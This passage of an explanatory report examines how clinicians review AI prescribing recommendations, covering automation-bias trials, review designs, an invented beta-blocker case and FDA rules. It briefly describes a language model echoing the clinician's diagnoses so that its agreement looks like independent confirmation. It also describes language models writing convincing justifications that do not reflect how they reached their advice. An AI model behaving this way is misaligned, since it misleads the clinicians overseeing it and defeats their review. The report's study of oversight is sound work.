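Expert reviewers rated the treatment plans as better with the tool (odds ratio 1.71, 1.25 to 2.34), but blood pressure treatment showed no sign of improvement. Among patients newly diagnosed with high blood pressure, 17% started treatment when clinicians had the tool and 24% when they did not, a difference that could be due to chance. Some benefits may be too rare to affect an average. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer credited the tool with helping her find an infant's heart defect she would otherwise have missed.

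Both studies tested the effect of giving clinicians a model's advice. Neither included patients treated by the model alone, so they can't show what difference the clinician's control made. They do show that decisions that look better may not measurably improve patients' health within two weeks.

### Approving without checking

Critics of mandatory review say that a rule can make clinicians click to approve a recommendation but can't make them pay attention to it. A hospital that relies on that approval may also test its software less carefully, so that r rises while d falls. Gitau expects the problem to grow, because specialists who hand routine work to software lose the practice they need to recognize its mistakes.

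Penda's early experience supports the critics. At first, clinicians with the tool left a red alert unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about the same as colleagues who could not see the alerts. This was partly because the alerts were slow and did not always appear. After Penda fixed these problems and began coaching, the rate fell to about 20%, while it stayed at 40% among colleagues without visible alerts.

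A clinic can get its staff to pay attention. But Penda did it partly by showing clinicians how their rate of unresolved alerts ranked against their colleagues', which rewards agreement with the model even when an alert is wrong and should be left unresolved. A clinic that wants genuine review would also have to credit justified refusals. The design of the review can also raise or lower d.

Even a quick glance by a clinician may do more good than harm. If clinicians stop only 20% of wrong recommendations and reject 2% of right ones, and the effort of each glance counts as 0.02 units of harm, review prevents 0.14 units and adds about 0.04. The danger is that everyone else will treat the glance as a thorough check.

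### Where doctors are scarce

Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, according to figures cited in the Nairobi trial, compared with 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. If a physician had to approve every prescription there, many patients would wait or go untreated, and C would have to include the consequences for them. With the invented values and 7% of recommendations wrong, review is no longer worthwhile once C reaches about 0.33.

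Just considering a model's advice takes time. In Korom's study, the median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. At those lengths, a clinician would see 29 patients instead of 37 in eight hours of consultations. The later trial found a median of 11 minutes in both groups, so the delay may be avoidable.

The reviewer doesn't have to be a physician. Clinical officers made all the decisions in Nairobi, and a pharmacist or nurse could review many prescriptions elsewhere. The quality of care also matters, not just its speed. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that 60% of deaths from treatable conditions in low- and middle-income countries are among people who had already reached the health system. The objection is hard to answer only where no qualified person is available and the choice is between unreviewed software and nothing. With the invented values, the software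 is better than nothing as long as fewer than 9% of its recommendations are wrong. That would justify an exception for such places, but not for a clinic with a doctor on site.

### Correct advice that clinicians reject

The Danish physicians gave too little weight to an AI result, and the Nairobi trial suggests that clinicians also reject good advice about real patients. A panel of six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 918 as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate. The clinical officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered their decision justified in 284 cases. Since only 82 alerts were rated neutral or unsafe, at least 634 of the 716 unjustified decisions concerned advice that the panel thought safe.

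During the first month of Korom's study, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after the tool had issued several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Nobody knows whether the clinician saw the alerts. The researchers thought that following them would probably have prevented or reduced the harm.

Most of this advice was conventional, and clinicians will probably reject unconventional advice more often. Suppose that 20% of a program's unusual recommendations are wrong and reviewers reject half of the correct ones. With the other values unchanged, review prevents 1.2 units of harm and causes 0.5, so it is still worthwhile. But suppose the correct ones are discoveries, as beta blockers for heart failure would have been in the 1970s, and each is worth five times as much as an ordinary recommendation. Review then causes 2.1 units of harm, which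 is more than it prevents.

Nobody at the time could have put the drugs' benefit into the formula, because no trial had measured it. The program's advice would have been indistinguishable from a mistake. Following it might also have been dangerous, since an ordinary starting dose could have harmed a weak heart. Acting on every unusual suggestion without review would expose patients to errors as well as discoveries, with no comparison group to tell them apart. A clinic that keeps rejecting the same suggestion has a reason to test it in a trial, and until then its patients receive a treatment with known results.

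### When the model does better alone

If a model makes better decisions alone than a clinician does using it, requiring approval for each recommendation could turn right answers into wrong ones. Several studies suggest that models do make better decisions alone, but only one of those below concerns the choice of treatment. Wang and colleagues had 250 physicians write plans for lung cancer cases with no help, with a medical reference tool, or with the company's system. The system raised the average score from 53 to 66 out of 100, but its own plans scored 19 points higher than those of the doctors who used it.

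The other studies concern diagnosis or written reports. *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomized trial of 70 clinicians, found that they were more accurate with a model than with traditional resources, whether the model gave its opinion before or after the clinician. In the 2024 trial of GPT-4 that Sánchez describes, access to the model barely helped the doctors. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the model itself outperformed the doctors without access to it by 16 percentage points. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* found no clear difference between assisted physicians and the AI alone, but the result was too imprecise to rule out a large difference in either direction.

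Other results support keeping a physician involved. In *AI-Based EMG Reporting*, AI alone did much worse than physicians at reporting on the electrical activity of nerves and muscles. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, health professionals preferred explanations about end-of-life care that AI had drafted and a physician had revised to those written by either alone.

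| Study | Task and measure | Clinicians alone | Clinicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Lung cancer plans, score out of 100 | 53 | 66 | about 85 |
| *From Tool to Teammate* | Diagnosis, accuracy | 75% | 82% or 85% | 90% |
| *AI-Based EMG Reporting* | Test reports, score out of 1 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts* | Explanations, share rated 4 or more | 65% | 85% | 53% |

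The gap between the model alone and the assisted clinicians in *From Tool to Teammate* could be due to chance. The gap in the lung cancer study is too large to be due to chance, but that study's scoring rewards completeness, so a doctor who chose the right treatment without including a fallback plan would lose points.

More importantly, the lung cancer doctors wrote their own plans with the system's help, rather than deciding whether to stop a finished recommendation. A reviewer who intervenes only when a recommendation looks dangerous would leave most of the model's good answers alone. The physicians who revised drafts came closer to this role, and in their case the combination of physician and model did best, although the task had little to do with choosing a drug.

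Accuracy also doesn't measure how severe the errors are. Suppose a model makes 10 errors in 100 cases, three of them severe (a harm of 10 each) and seven mild (a harm of 1 each), for a total harm of 37. With a clinician in charge, there are 15 errors but only one is severe, so the total harm is 24, which is lower even though the model is more accurate. The reverse could also happen, and none of these studies followed real patients to find out. The studies are good evidence that a clinician doesn't always improve a model's answer, but weak evidence for letting a model prescribe by itself.

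### Reviewing only some recommendations

Under the formula, review can be worthwhile for some kinds of recommendation and not others, because r varies between them. Suppose 950 of 1,000 recommendations follow the guideline and 1% of those are wrong, while the other 50 depart from it and 20% of those are wrong. With the original invented values, reviewing all 1,000 prevents 117 units of harm and costs 198. Reviewing only the 50 departures prevents 60 and costs 9.

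A rule that required review only for departures from guidelines would catch the beta blocker in a clinic that follows American or British guidance. It might miss the drug in a clinic that follows the European Society of Hypertension, which counts beta blockers among the major drugs for high blood pressure. The rule would also miss advice that fits the guideline but not the patient. The Swedish patient who wrongly received a beta blocker had a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation on record, so the prescription would not have been reviewed.

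Requiring review only for drugs that are new to the patient would catch the invented suggestion under any guideline. This rule exempts renewals, which Utah already lets software handle without a doctor in some cases. One careless approval could therefore keep the patient on a needless beta blocker for years. The rule also does not cover advice to stop a drug, which can be riskier than advice to start one if the drug is a beta blocker that controls the patient's heart rhythm.

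A list of high-risk drugs would probably include anticoagulants, insulin and opioids, but it might well not include an ordinary beta blocker tablet. In that case, the hypothetical patient would get the drug without any review. The list would work better if it took the patient into account, for example by requiring review of any beta blocker for someone who has asthma or takes verapamil.

Letting the software decide what needs review is riskier than any of these. Penda's color ratings tracked quality imperfectly. The raters found treatment errors in 68% of visits that ended with a red rating for treatment, 54% of those that ended yellow and 34% of those that ended green. A program that suggests a beta blocker because it failed to detect that the patient has no indication for one is unlikely to mark the suggestion as doubtful.

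For the invented patient, the safest of the partial rules is to review every recommendation to start or stop a drug and any dose change that departs from the guideline. Renewals and routine dose changes could go ahead without review if a clinician looks at the whole list of drugs from time to time. Clinicians would still have to review many sound suggestions, such as adding an ACE inhibitor to the patient's amlodipine. If only 1% of suggestions of that kind were wrong, letting them through would be better under the invented values. Before relaxing the rule, a clinic would need to measure its own software's error rate for that kind of suggestion, rather than rely on an average over all the software's advice.

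## Which forms of review catch wrong recommendations

A clinic that requires review must also decide what reviewers see, when they see it and whether anyone checks their decisions. A good design helps reviewers stop more wrong recommendations without rejecting more right ones. Researchers have mostly tested these designs on diagnosis, so the results apply only partly to prescribing.

### Hiding doubtful advice

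To avoid misleading clinicians, software could hide the advice most likely to be wrong and leave those decisions to them. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* with 259 clinicians who treat hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous failure of breathing. Its three common causes each have a standard treatment: antibiotics for pneumonia, intravenous diuretics for heart failure, and steroids for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lasting narrowing of the airways. A patient can have any combination of the three causes, so each case required three decisions.

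Each clinician worked through nine cases based on real patients, the first three without AI. In the other six, a model scored the likelihood of each cause from 0 to 100. One group of 125 clinicians saw every score. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the doubtful scores. Before starting, they had to confirm that they understood the message to mean neither yes nor no. The table covers only the decisions on which the model was mostly wrong.

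| | Correct treatment decisions | Treated without needing it | Untreated despite needing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Wrong predictions shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Doubtful predictions hidden | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Wrong predictions lowered accuracy by 12 percentage points, and hiding them reduced that loss by 5 points. The researchers compared each group with the cases without AI rather than with the other group, so the 5-point difference could be due to chance. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness may also explain part of the drop in accuracy on the later cases.

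Hiding the predictions reduced unnecessary treatment to its level without AI, but undertreatment remained as high as when clinicians saw the wrong predictions. Some clinicians may have taken the missing score as a "no" despite the instructions. Others may have thought more about the causes that still had a score. Undertreatment rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used a decision support tool and by 2 among those who had, but the second group was small and included more physicians.

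Hiding advice reduced errors like prescribing a needless beta blocker. But it could also lead a clinician to leave out a beta blocker that a patient with a weak heart needs. Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreatment may be a worse error than overtreatment in respiratory failure. For the invented patient, who can safely wait for a second drug, hiding a doubtful suggestion would do very little harm.

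In practice, it is hard to know which suggestions to hide. The researchers used the correct diagnoses to identify the wrong predictions, and hid a few correct ones as well to imitate an imperfect system. Real software has to estimate how reliable its suggestions are. Suppose it makes 100 suggestions, 10 of them wrong, and hides the 15 it rates as least certain, which include 6 of the wrong ones. The clinician loses 9 correct suggestions and still sees 4 wrong ones, and may trust those 4 more because the software appears to have filtered out its mistakes.

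### Warning clinicians about reliability

Software can also show the advice with a warning. The team that tested planted errors on 44 AI-trained physicians has since tried this on 72 others (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, preprint, June 2026). The physicians received six cases adapted from real ones, with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, along with a numerical rating and a traffic-light color for each recommendation.

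A copy of the trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva gives the rule for the colors. Three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the program averages the ratings. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it is above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%. Suppose the usual accuracy is 80%. Ratings of 85%, 70% and 60% average 72%, so the light is red. Ratings of 95%, 90% and 85% average 90%, so the light is orange even though all three ratings are high.

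Qazi and colleagues report that the physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the group's earlier trial, planted errors lowered scores by about 14 points, so warnings might recover roughly half of such a loss. This comparison is rough because the two trials involved different physicians, models and errors. The 7.6 points are an average over all six cases and don't measure how many of the planted errors the physicians caught. The physicians saw the traffic light and the general accuracy figure together, so the trial cannot separate their effects.

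Three models that have read the guidelines would probably give the invented patient's beta blocker a red light. They would be less useful when the record is wrong or incomplete. If the record contains a false diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, all three may approve an anticoagulant, and if nobody has entered the patient's migraines, all three may reject a beta blocker that would help. GPT-5.1 was also rating advice from its own product line and could make the same mistakes. Clinicians can read the warnings in seconds, but a green light can reassure them too much. In Nairobi, raters found treatment errors in a third of the visits that ended with a green rating.

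### Deciding before seeing the advice

A clinician who has to choose a drug before seeing the software's recommendation reads the record without that answer in mind. If the software then recommends a different drug, the disagreement is easy to see. Several trials have compared this order with the usual one, in which the clinician sees the recommendation first.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 153 primary care physicians to name the diseases in 12 photographs of skin. An AI suggested diagnoses, which were right about 79% of the time. Some physicians answered first, then saw the suggestion and answered again. The others answered with the suggestion on the screen, then again after it disappeared.

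The study appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, presents the order (deciding first or seeing the AI first) as mattering almost as much as the participants' level of training. The evidence for physicians is weaker than that. Their final accuracy differed by about 2 percentage points between the two orders, and the plausible range runs from 9 points in favor of deciding first to 5 points in favor of seeing the AI first.

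The evidence for the claim comes mostly from a count of "deferential" physicians, meaning those who were right only when the AI was right. Their share was 19 percentage points higher when physicians saw the AI's answer first, with an explanation from a language model. But the photographs were so difficult that physicians working alone ranked the correct disease first only 11.5% of the time. At that rate, a physician who ignored the AI would get both of two such cases wrong 78% of the time, and each physician saw only two or three cases in which the AI was wrong. Many of the "deferential" physicians may therefore just not have known the answer. The same problem affects the study's finding that wrong suggestions hardly lowered physicians' accuracy, because their accuracy was already low.

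Everett and colleagues also found similar results for the two orders in *From Tool to Teammate*. Accuracy was 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when it went second. The study included only 70 clinicians, so that gap is no reason to prefer either order.

The trial did find a problem with asking the AI second. When the clinician's three diagnoses were included in the model's input, its answer contained all three in 48% of the sampled cases, compared with 3% when they were not included. A clinician could easily mistake that agreement for independent confirmation. To avoid this, the software could generate its suggestion before the clinician enters anything and keep it hidden until afterwards.

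Fogliato, Wilson and Fisher (2022) found in *Who Goes First?*, a radiology study, that asking participants for a provisional decision before showing them the AI's advice did not lengthen the task. However, participants who had to decide first rated the advice as less useful, which might make such a system harder to introduce.

Software can show its advice only when it differs from the person's answer. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* tested this on people judging whether two photographs showed the same face. They kept a correct answer 84% of the time when the advice was wrong, and changed a wrong answer 59% of the time when the advice was correct. They therefore told good advice from bad fairly well, but their overall performance was not clearly better than with ordinary advice.

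Whether such advice helps on balance depends on how often it is wrong. The advice contradicted people's own judgment in 74% of the cases where it was wrong and 11% of those where it was correct. People would abandon about 12 right answers per 100 cases with wrong advice and fix about 6 wrong answers per 100 cases with correct advice. At those rates, the advice corrects more errors than it causes as long as less than about a third of it is wrong. Most software is wrong less often than that overall, but its unusual drug suggestions might be wrong more often.

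The British general practitioners in Goddard's prescribing experiment also chose a drug before they saw advice. When the advice was wrong, they still abandoned roughly a third of their correct choices. Deciding first lets clinicians see when the advice contradicts their judgment, but they then need a good way to settle the disagreement.

### Explaining the recommendation

If the software explains its advice by listing the facts behind it, a clinician should be able to see when those facts don't justify it. Jabbour's group tested this in an earlier study of acute respiratory failure (*JAMA*, 2023). Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* reports that about 450 doctors, nurses and physician assistants took part and that their diagnoses were 73% accurate without AI.

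A sound model raised the clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with an explanation. The clinicians also saw predictions from deliberately biased models. One of these tended to diagnose heart failure in overweight people, and its explanation highlighted body fat as the reason. Biased predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without an explanation and by 9.1 with one. The explanations recovered only about a fifth of the loss, even though they pointed to irrelevant information. In the sepsis study, too, adding an explanation barely changed how far the advice shifted doctors' doses.

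Two studies of skin diagnosis are more favorable to explanations. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024) found that 76 dermatologists were more accurate with explained predictions than with predictions alone. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), clinicians agreed with the AI 79.5% of the time when it gave explanations and 77.1% when it did not. Although more agreement helps when the AI is right, it does harm when the AI is wrong, so explanations are a poor safeguard.

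Fluent explanations from language models may be the riskiest kind for people who can't check them. Xu and colleagues also tested 623 members of the public, who had to tell melanoma from harmless moles. When a language model explained the predictions, correct ones raised participants' accuracy by 13.4 points and incorrect ones lowered it by 21.1, the largest gain and loss of any format tested. Physicians gained least from these explanations, though the difference from a plain prediction could be due to chance. The explanations did bring physicians' confidence closer to their actual accuracy than it was without AI.

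For the invented patient, the software's explanation might list a blood pressure above target, a pulse of 72 and no asthma. These findings are accurate and show that the drug would probably be safe, but they don't show why a beta blocker would be better than an ACE inhibitor. An explanation would be more useful if it had to name the indication, or state that the record contains none, because the clinician could check that in a few seconds.

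### Adding a pharmacist

A second professional may know something the first does not, and pharmacists already check prescriptions in many hospitals. Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, tested whether a language model could help pharmacists do this. The researchers wrote 40 complex cases from 16 specialties, based on mistakes reported in a Singapore hospital, with 91 prescribing errors among them. A typical patient had 13 drug orders. Six pharmacists reviewed some cases alone and others with comments from Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

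The pharmacists found 46% of the errors alone and 61% with the model. Of the errors that could cause serious harm, they found 66% with the model, about one and a half times their rate without it. The model alone found 52% of these. The results are promising, but the study had only six pharmacists, so the overall difference between the three approaches could be due to chance.

The pharmacists did worse with the model on one kind of error, wrong dosing instructions. They found 52% of these alone and 43% with the model's comments. Ong and colleagues note that the model had no specially selected or up-to-date dosing guidelines, and they compare the result with a study in which inaccurate AI predictions made radiologists perform worse. A pharmacist who reads the model's comments first can make the same kind of mistake as the doctor whose work they are checking.

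If clinicians stop 60 of 100 wrong suggestions and a pharmacist working alone catches 46% of the remaining 40, about 22 still reach patients. If the pharmacist catches 61%, about 16 do. In practice, more would probably reach patients, because the errors that the first reviewer misses tend to be harder to spot and both reviewers rely on the same record. A pharmacist who telephones the patient has a better chance of finding information missing from the record.

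Thorough checking takes time. The pharmacists in Singapore had 90 minutes for seven or eight cases, or roughly 12 minutes each. The model also adds false leads, and even with its help, 43% of the problems that pharmacists reported did not match the expert panel's list. A general practice would not have time to check every prescription this way, but it could check the few suggestions that depart from standard practice.

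### Asking for an indication

Warnings and explanations rely on the clinician to notice that a patient has no reason to take the drug. A fixed rule can check for one whenever the software suggests starting a beta blocker. The rule searches the record for an indication, and if it finds none, it either blocks the suggestion or prompts the clinician for a reason.

The invented patient's record lists high blood pressure, which beta blockers treat, so a rule that accepts any condition the drug can treat would let the suggestion through. The rule has to require a compelling indication, such as angina, an arrhythmia or heart failure in which the heart pumps weakly. It could accept high blood pressure alone only after the patient has tried the first-choice drugs. The invented patient takes only amlodipine and has no compelling indication, so this stricter rule would stop the beta blocker.

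The rule flags sound suggestions when the records are incomplete. Suppose the software suggests beta blockers for 1,000 patients, of whom 800 have a good reason to take them and 200 do not. If the records omit the reason for 10% of those 800, the rule flags 280 suggestions, 80 of them wrongly. If the records omit it for 30%, the rule flags 440, more than half of them wrongly. For example, it would flag a beta blocker suggested for migraines if the migraines appear only in a doctor's free-text notes.

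Errors in the record can also let a needless drug through. A false diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, like those in the Swedish clinics, would satisfy the rule. A code for suspected angina could continue to satisfy it for years after doctors ruled angina out. Such a rule checks the record's entries, so the clinician still has to confirm that they are true.

Asking for a reason is therefore safer than blocking the drug. If the clinician answers "migraine", the suggestion can go ahead and the record improves. The clinician should choose from a list of accepted reasons, because someone in a hurry could type "hypertension" into an empty box.

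The rule would defeat its purpose if it flagged too many prescriptions. If it had covered doctors' own orders in Derington's study of veterans, it would have flagged nearly nine in ten of the new beta blocker prescriptions. Ong and colleagues cite findings that physicians override as many as 95% of safety alerts. Applying the rule only to software suggestions would irritate doctors less, because holding back a suggestion doesn't interrupt anyone's work.

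Older evidence supports rule-based systems in general. Ong and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 68 trials in which such systems improved doctors' prescribing by 4.4% (95% confidence interval 2.6% to 6.2%). The trials covered many kinds of prompts, so the figure doesn't measure how well an indication check would work, but it suggests that a clinic should expect a modest improvement.

### Training clinicians

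The trials so far give little reason to rely on training, although it needs no change to the software. The 44 physicians in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* had all taken a course on AI, yet planted errors still lowered their scores. The 72 physicians in the later trial had at least 10 hours of training, and on-screen warnings still improved their results.

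Simple instructions have not worked well either. The medical students in Lyell's study knew that alerts could be wrong and that they should check them, but most still missed the dangerous drug when no alert appeared. The clinicians in Jabbour's study had to show they understood what a hidden prediction meant, but still undertreated patients.

These studies had no untrained group for comparison. To measure the effect of training, researchers would have to randomly assign some physicians to a course and then give everyone the same mix of right and wrong advice. Medical schools are starting to try courses. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year students heard a lecture on what AI can and cannot do and then worked with a chatbot.

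Knowledge of medicine may protect clinicians more than knowledge of AI does. In the skin study, medical students deferred to the AI more than physicians did, and people with less expertise in skin disease also deferred more.

### Reviewing the beta blocker step by step

One review can combine the best-supported designs. A randomized trial found that warnings help. Having clinicians decide before they see the recommendation has weaker evidence but costs little. Pharmacist review is expensive, so it should be limited to selected cases. Hiding doubtful advice, explanations, and training each have too little support to serve as the main safeguard.

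The number of options on the screen also matters. RheumNow's *Can EMR Treatment Suggestions Improve Decision Making?* (2025) describes a trial in which 402 American primary care physicians considered two cases, about surgery for an arthritic hip and opioids for back pain. They could keep the current plan or switch to a better alternative. When the screen showed one alternative, 44% switched, compared with 62% when it showed two or more. Showing more than two brought no further gain. A clinician who sees only "add a beta blocker" may likewise find it harder to choose something else.

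| Step | What happens with the invented patient | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The clinician asks about missing facts and chooses a drug before seeing the advice. | The patient reports no migraine, tremor or asthma. The clinician chooses an ACE inhibitor. | Trials compared the order of advice in diagnosis. Untested for prescribing. |
| 2. A rule checks the suggestion for a compelling indication. | The rule finds none and asks for a reason. | Trials support prescribing rules in general, but did not single out this one. |
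| 3. The software shows its suggestion with a reliability warning. | The beta blocker appears with a red light. | One trial in diagnosis, still a preprint. Untested for prescribing. |
| 4. The screen also shows two standard alternatives. | An ACE inhibitor and a thiazide-type diuretic appear beside the beta blocker. | Tested on treatment choices in invented cases, including one about opioids. |
| 5. A pharmacist checks the decision if the clinician has switched to the software's drug. | The clinician keeps the ACE inhibitor, so no check is necessary. | A small study of pharmacists finding prescribing errors. This trigger is untested. |

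The trigger in the last step adapts Xu and colleagues' suggestion to ask for a second human opinion when AI advice substantially changes a first assessment. It sends the pharmacist the cases in which the software may have misled someone. It would miss a clinician who had chosen the beta blocker from the start, so the clinic should also send the pharmacist any beta blocker for which the rule found no indication.

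The first step probably matters most, because no later step can supply a fact that only the patient knows. If the patient mentioned frequent migraines, the clinician would add them to the record and the rule would allow the beta blocker. The clinician might then switch the patient from the ACE inhibitor to the beta blocker, and the pharmacist would check for asthma, verapamil or fluoxetine before the patient took the first tablet.

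## What the law requires and who answers for harm

US federal law does not require clinics to follow steps like these. It regulates the companies that make medical software, and it exempts some programs because a clinician could check their advice, whether or not anyone does.

### The American test for decision support

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software that helps to diagnose or treat disease can count as one. In 2016 Congress exempted decision support that meets four conditions. According to FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's guidance to industry, exempt software:

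- does not analyze medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as the tracing of an electrocardiogram;
- works with medical information, such as diagnoses, test results, guidelines and published studies;
- makes recommendations to a health professional, not a patient, and does not replace or direct that person's judgment;
- lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

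Software that fails any of these conditions is a device, and its maker may need the FDA's permission to sell it. Congress also let the health secretary bring exempt software back under regulation, after public comment, if the software would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences.

Programs that read electrocardiograms count as medical devices because they analyze a pattern. Swedish doctors accepted nearly half of such software's false diagnoses, so device regulation alone does not prevent automation bias. The FDA's examples of exempt software include an alert that a patient with asthma should not take a beta blocker that acts throughout the body. A rule that checks for an indication would probably be exempt too, if the clinician could see what it had searched for.

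The FDA recommends that developers meet the condition on independent review by describing the intended users and patients, the information the software uses, and how they built and tested it. It also recommends that the output point out missing or unexpected information about the patient. For the invented patient, a program that followed this advice could show that it had looked for an indication and found none.

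These recommendations concern what the software allows clinicians to do. The FDA says developers may sometimes need to test whether users can understand the information, but it sets no minimum share of wrong recommendations that clinicians must catch. A program could qualify even if busy doctors rarely open the screen that shows its reasons.

If software does count as a device, the U.S. Code's *General provisions respecting control of devices intended for human use* also allows the FDA to issue a regulation permitting its use only with a licensed practitioner's authorization. But a doctor who authorizes the use of a program has not necessarily checked each of its recommendations.

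### Automation bias and the 2026 revision

The FDA warns in its guidance that automation bias can lead to errors of both commission and omission, and that it increases when a decision is urgent. The agency therefore does not exempt software for urgent decisions, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the advice. This is one reason a program that detects sepsis and sounds an alarm counts as a device.

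In *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), the law firm Cooley objects that the FDA supports its concern with a single 2004 paper from an aeronautics institute. The criticism of the citation is fair, but later medical experiments give better evidence that the bias exists. They give less support to the claim that urgency increases it. The pathologists in Rosbach's study relied more on the program under time pressure, but they did not abandon correct answers for wrong ones more often.

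The FDA published its first final guidance on clinical decision support software in September 2022, replaced it on January 6, 2026, and reissued it with a small correction on January 29. The 2022 version linked automation bias to software that gives one answer instead of a list, as Mondaq's *Developers Take Note* explains. The new version instead covers the bias in its discussion of independent review. Faruq and Deoras (2026), two FDA officials, confirm in their presentation *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* that urgency also remains a factor in independent review.

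The most important change concerns software that recommends a single treatment. The FDA still says that such software fails the condition on supporting a professional's judgment, but it no longer intends to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The software remains a device, so Cooley's description of it as exempt isn't quite right. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, points out that the FDA can still enforce the rules if it later decides that a product needs regulation.

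The new policy should not cover a program that suggests only a beta blocker for the invented patient, because an ACE inhibitor, an angiotensin receptor blocker and a thiazide-type diuretic would all be appropriate. But the National Law Review notes that the guidance doesn't explain how the FDA will judge whether an option is the only appropriate one. The agency's own generous examples include software that recommends a specific antibiotic, even though doctors can often choose among several. A developer could argue that the policy should also cover software that recommends a single blood pressure drug.

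### The Boston model and a language model under the test

The Boston hypertension model uses diagnoses, laboratory results and blood pressure readings from clinic visits. The FDA generally treats readings from separate visits as medical information rather than a pattern, so these inputs would probably not make the model a device. A version that analyzed continuous readings from a wearable monitor would be a device.

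How the model presents its advice matters more. The FDA accepts a ranked list of treatment options, which the Boston model can produce by showing the probability for each drug class. If it showed only the beta blocker, it would be a device, and its developers would have to rely on the FDA's leniency toward single recommendations, which is doubtful.

To be exempt, the model would also have to let clinicians review the basis for its recommendations. In one FDA example, an exempt program ranks cancer drugs using a database of clinical studies and shows the clinician the full reports, the studies that best match the patient, and each drug's warnings. In another, a similar program for depression is a device because it does not provide the reports or identify the closest studies. A third program, trained on 100,000 mammography cases, is also a device because clinicians cannot tell which facts it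 considered, whether its developers tested it on separate data, or which variables affected its advice.

The Boston model could do better than the mammography program. It bases each prediction on similar past patients, so it could show how many there were, how they resembled the new patient and how much their results varied. The developers would have to disclose that all the records came from one medical center and that no trial had tested the recommendations. Cooley lists predicting a patient's response to treatment among the functions that make software a device, which seems to include this model. But one of the FDA's examples of exempt software works out which class of allergy drug is likely to help a patient most. If the Boston model showed a list and disclosed enough, its developers would have a good argument for exemption.

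Exemption would not make the advice sound. A clinician could study every similar patient on the screen and still miss confounding by indication.

A language model that reads only the text of a record could also meet the conditions on inputs. But the model in the NHS study had instructions to propose a specific action, and "Stop verapamil immediately" directs a clinician instead of offering options. Independent review is the larger difficulty, because a language model can write a convincing justification that does not reflect how it arrived at the advice, and most clinicians could not work out from a description of its training data why it chose a beta blocker. The law firm Orrick concludes in *FDA Eases Oversight for AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearables* (2026) that developers of opaque language models should still expect device regulation.

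A tool that quotes the relevant guideline, gives its date and shows how the patient's facts match it would have a better case, because the clinician could check the recommendation against the guideline without understanding the model. A general chatbot may avoid the test altogether, even though doctors can ask it which drug to prescribe, because a product's status depends on its intended use and the company might not market the chatbot for medicine.

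### The FDA's plans for generative AI

Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* counts about 1,450 authorized AI devices but found none that used generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. According to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026), UpDoc announced on June 25, 2026 that the FDA had cleared what the company calls the first medical software to use language models with patients. MedTech Dive later reported that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. Both reports could be right if UpDoc had not yet put its cleared product on the market.

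In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how it should regulate medical devices that use generative AI. In its discussion paper, the agency proposes to judge risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) describes a scale that runs from software that calculates a health risk score to software that prescribes medication by itself. Software that suggests adding a beta blocker falls between the two. The risk could rise during a conversation, because a chatbot may begin with general information and end by telling the user what to do.

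Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA is considering tests based on how clinicians qualify to practice. Developers would first test a model's knowledge and safety, then confirm the results in clinical use, which they could do by running the model alongside normal care without letting it affect patients. Such a test would show how often the model suggested the beta blocker without an indication, before any patient took it.

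The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. That would suit models that change often, but the monitoring would have to check whether the drugs clinicians accepted were indicated. The paper changes no rules, and comments are due by October 19, 2026.

### Europe's duty of human oversight

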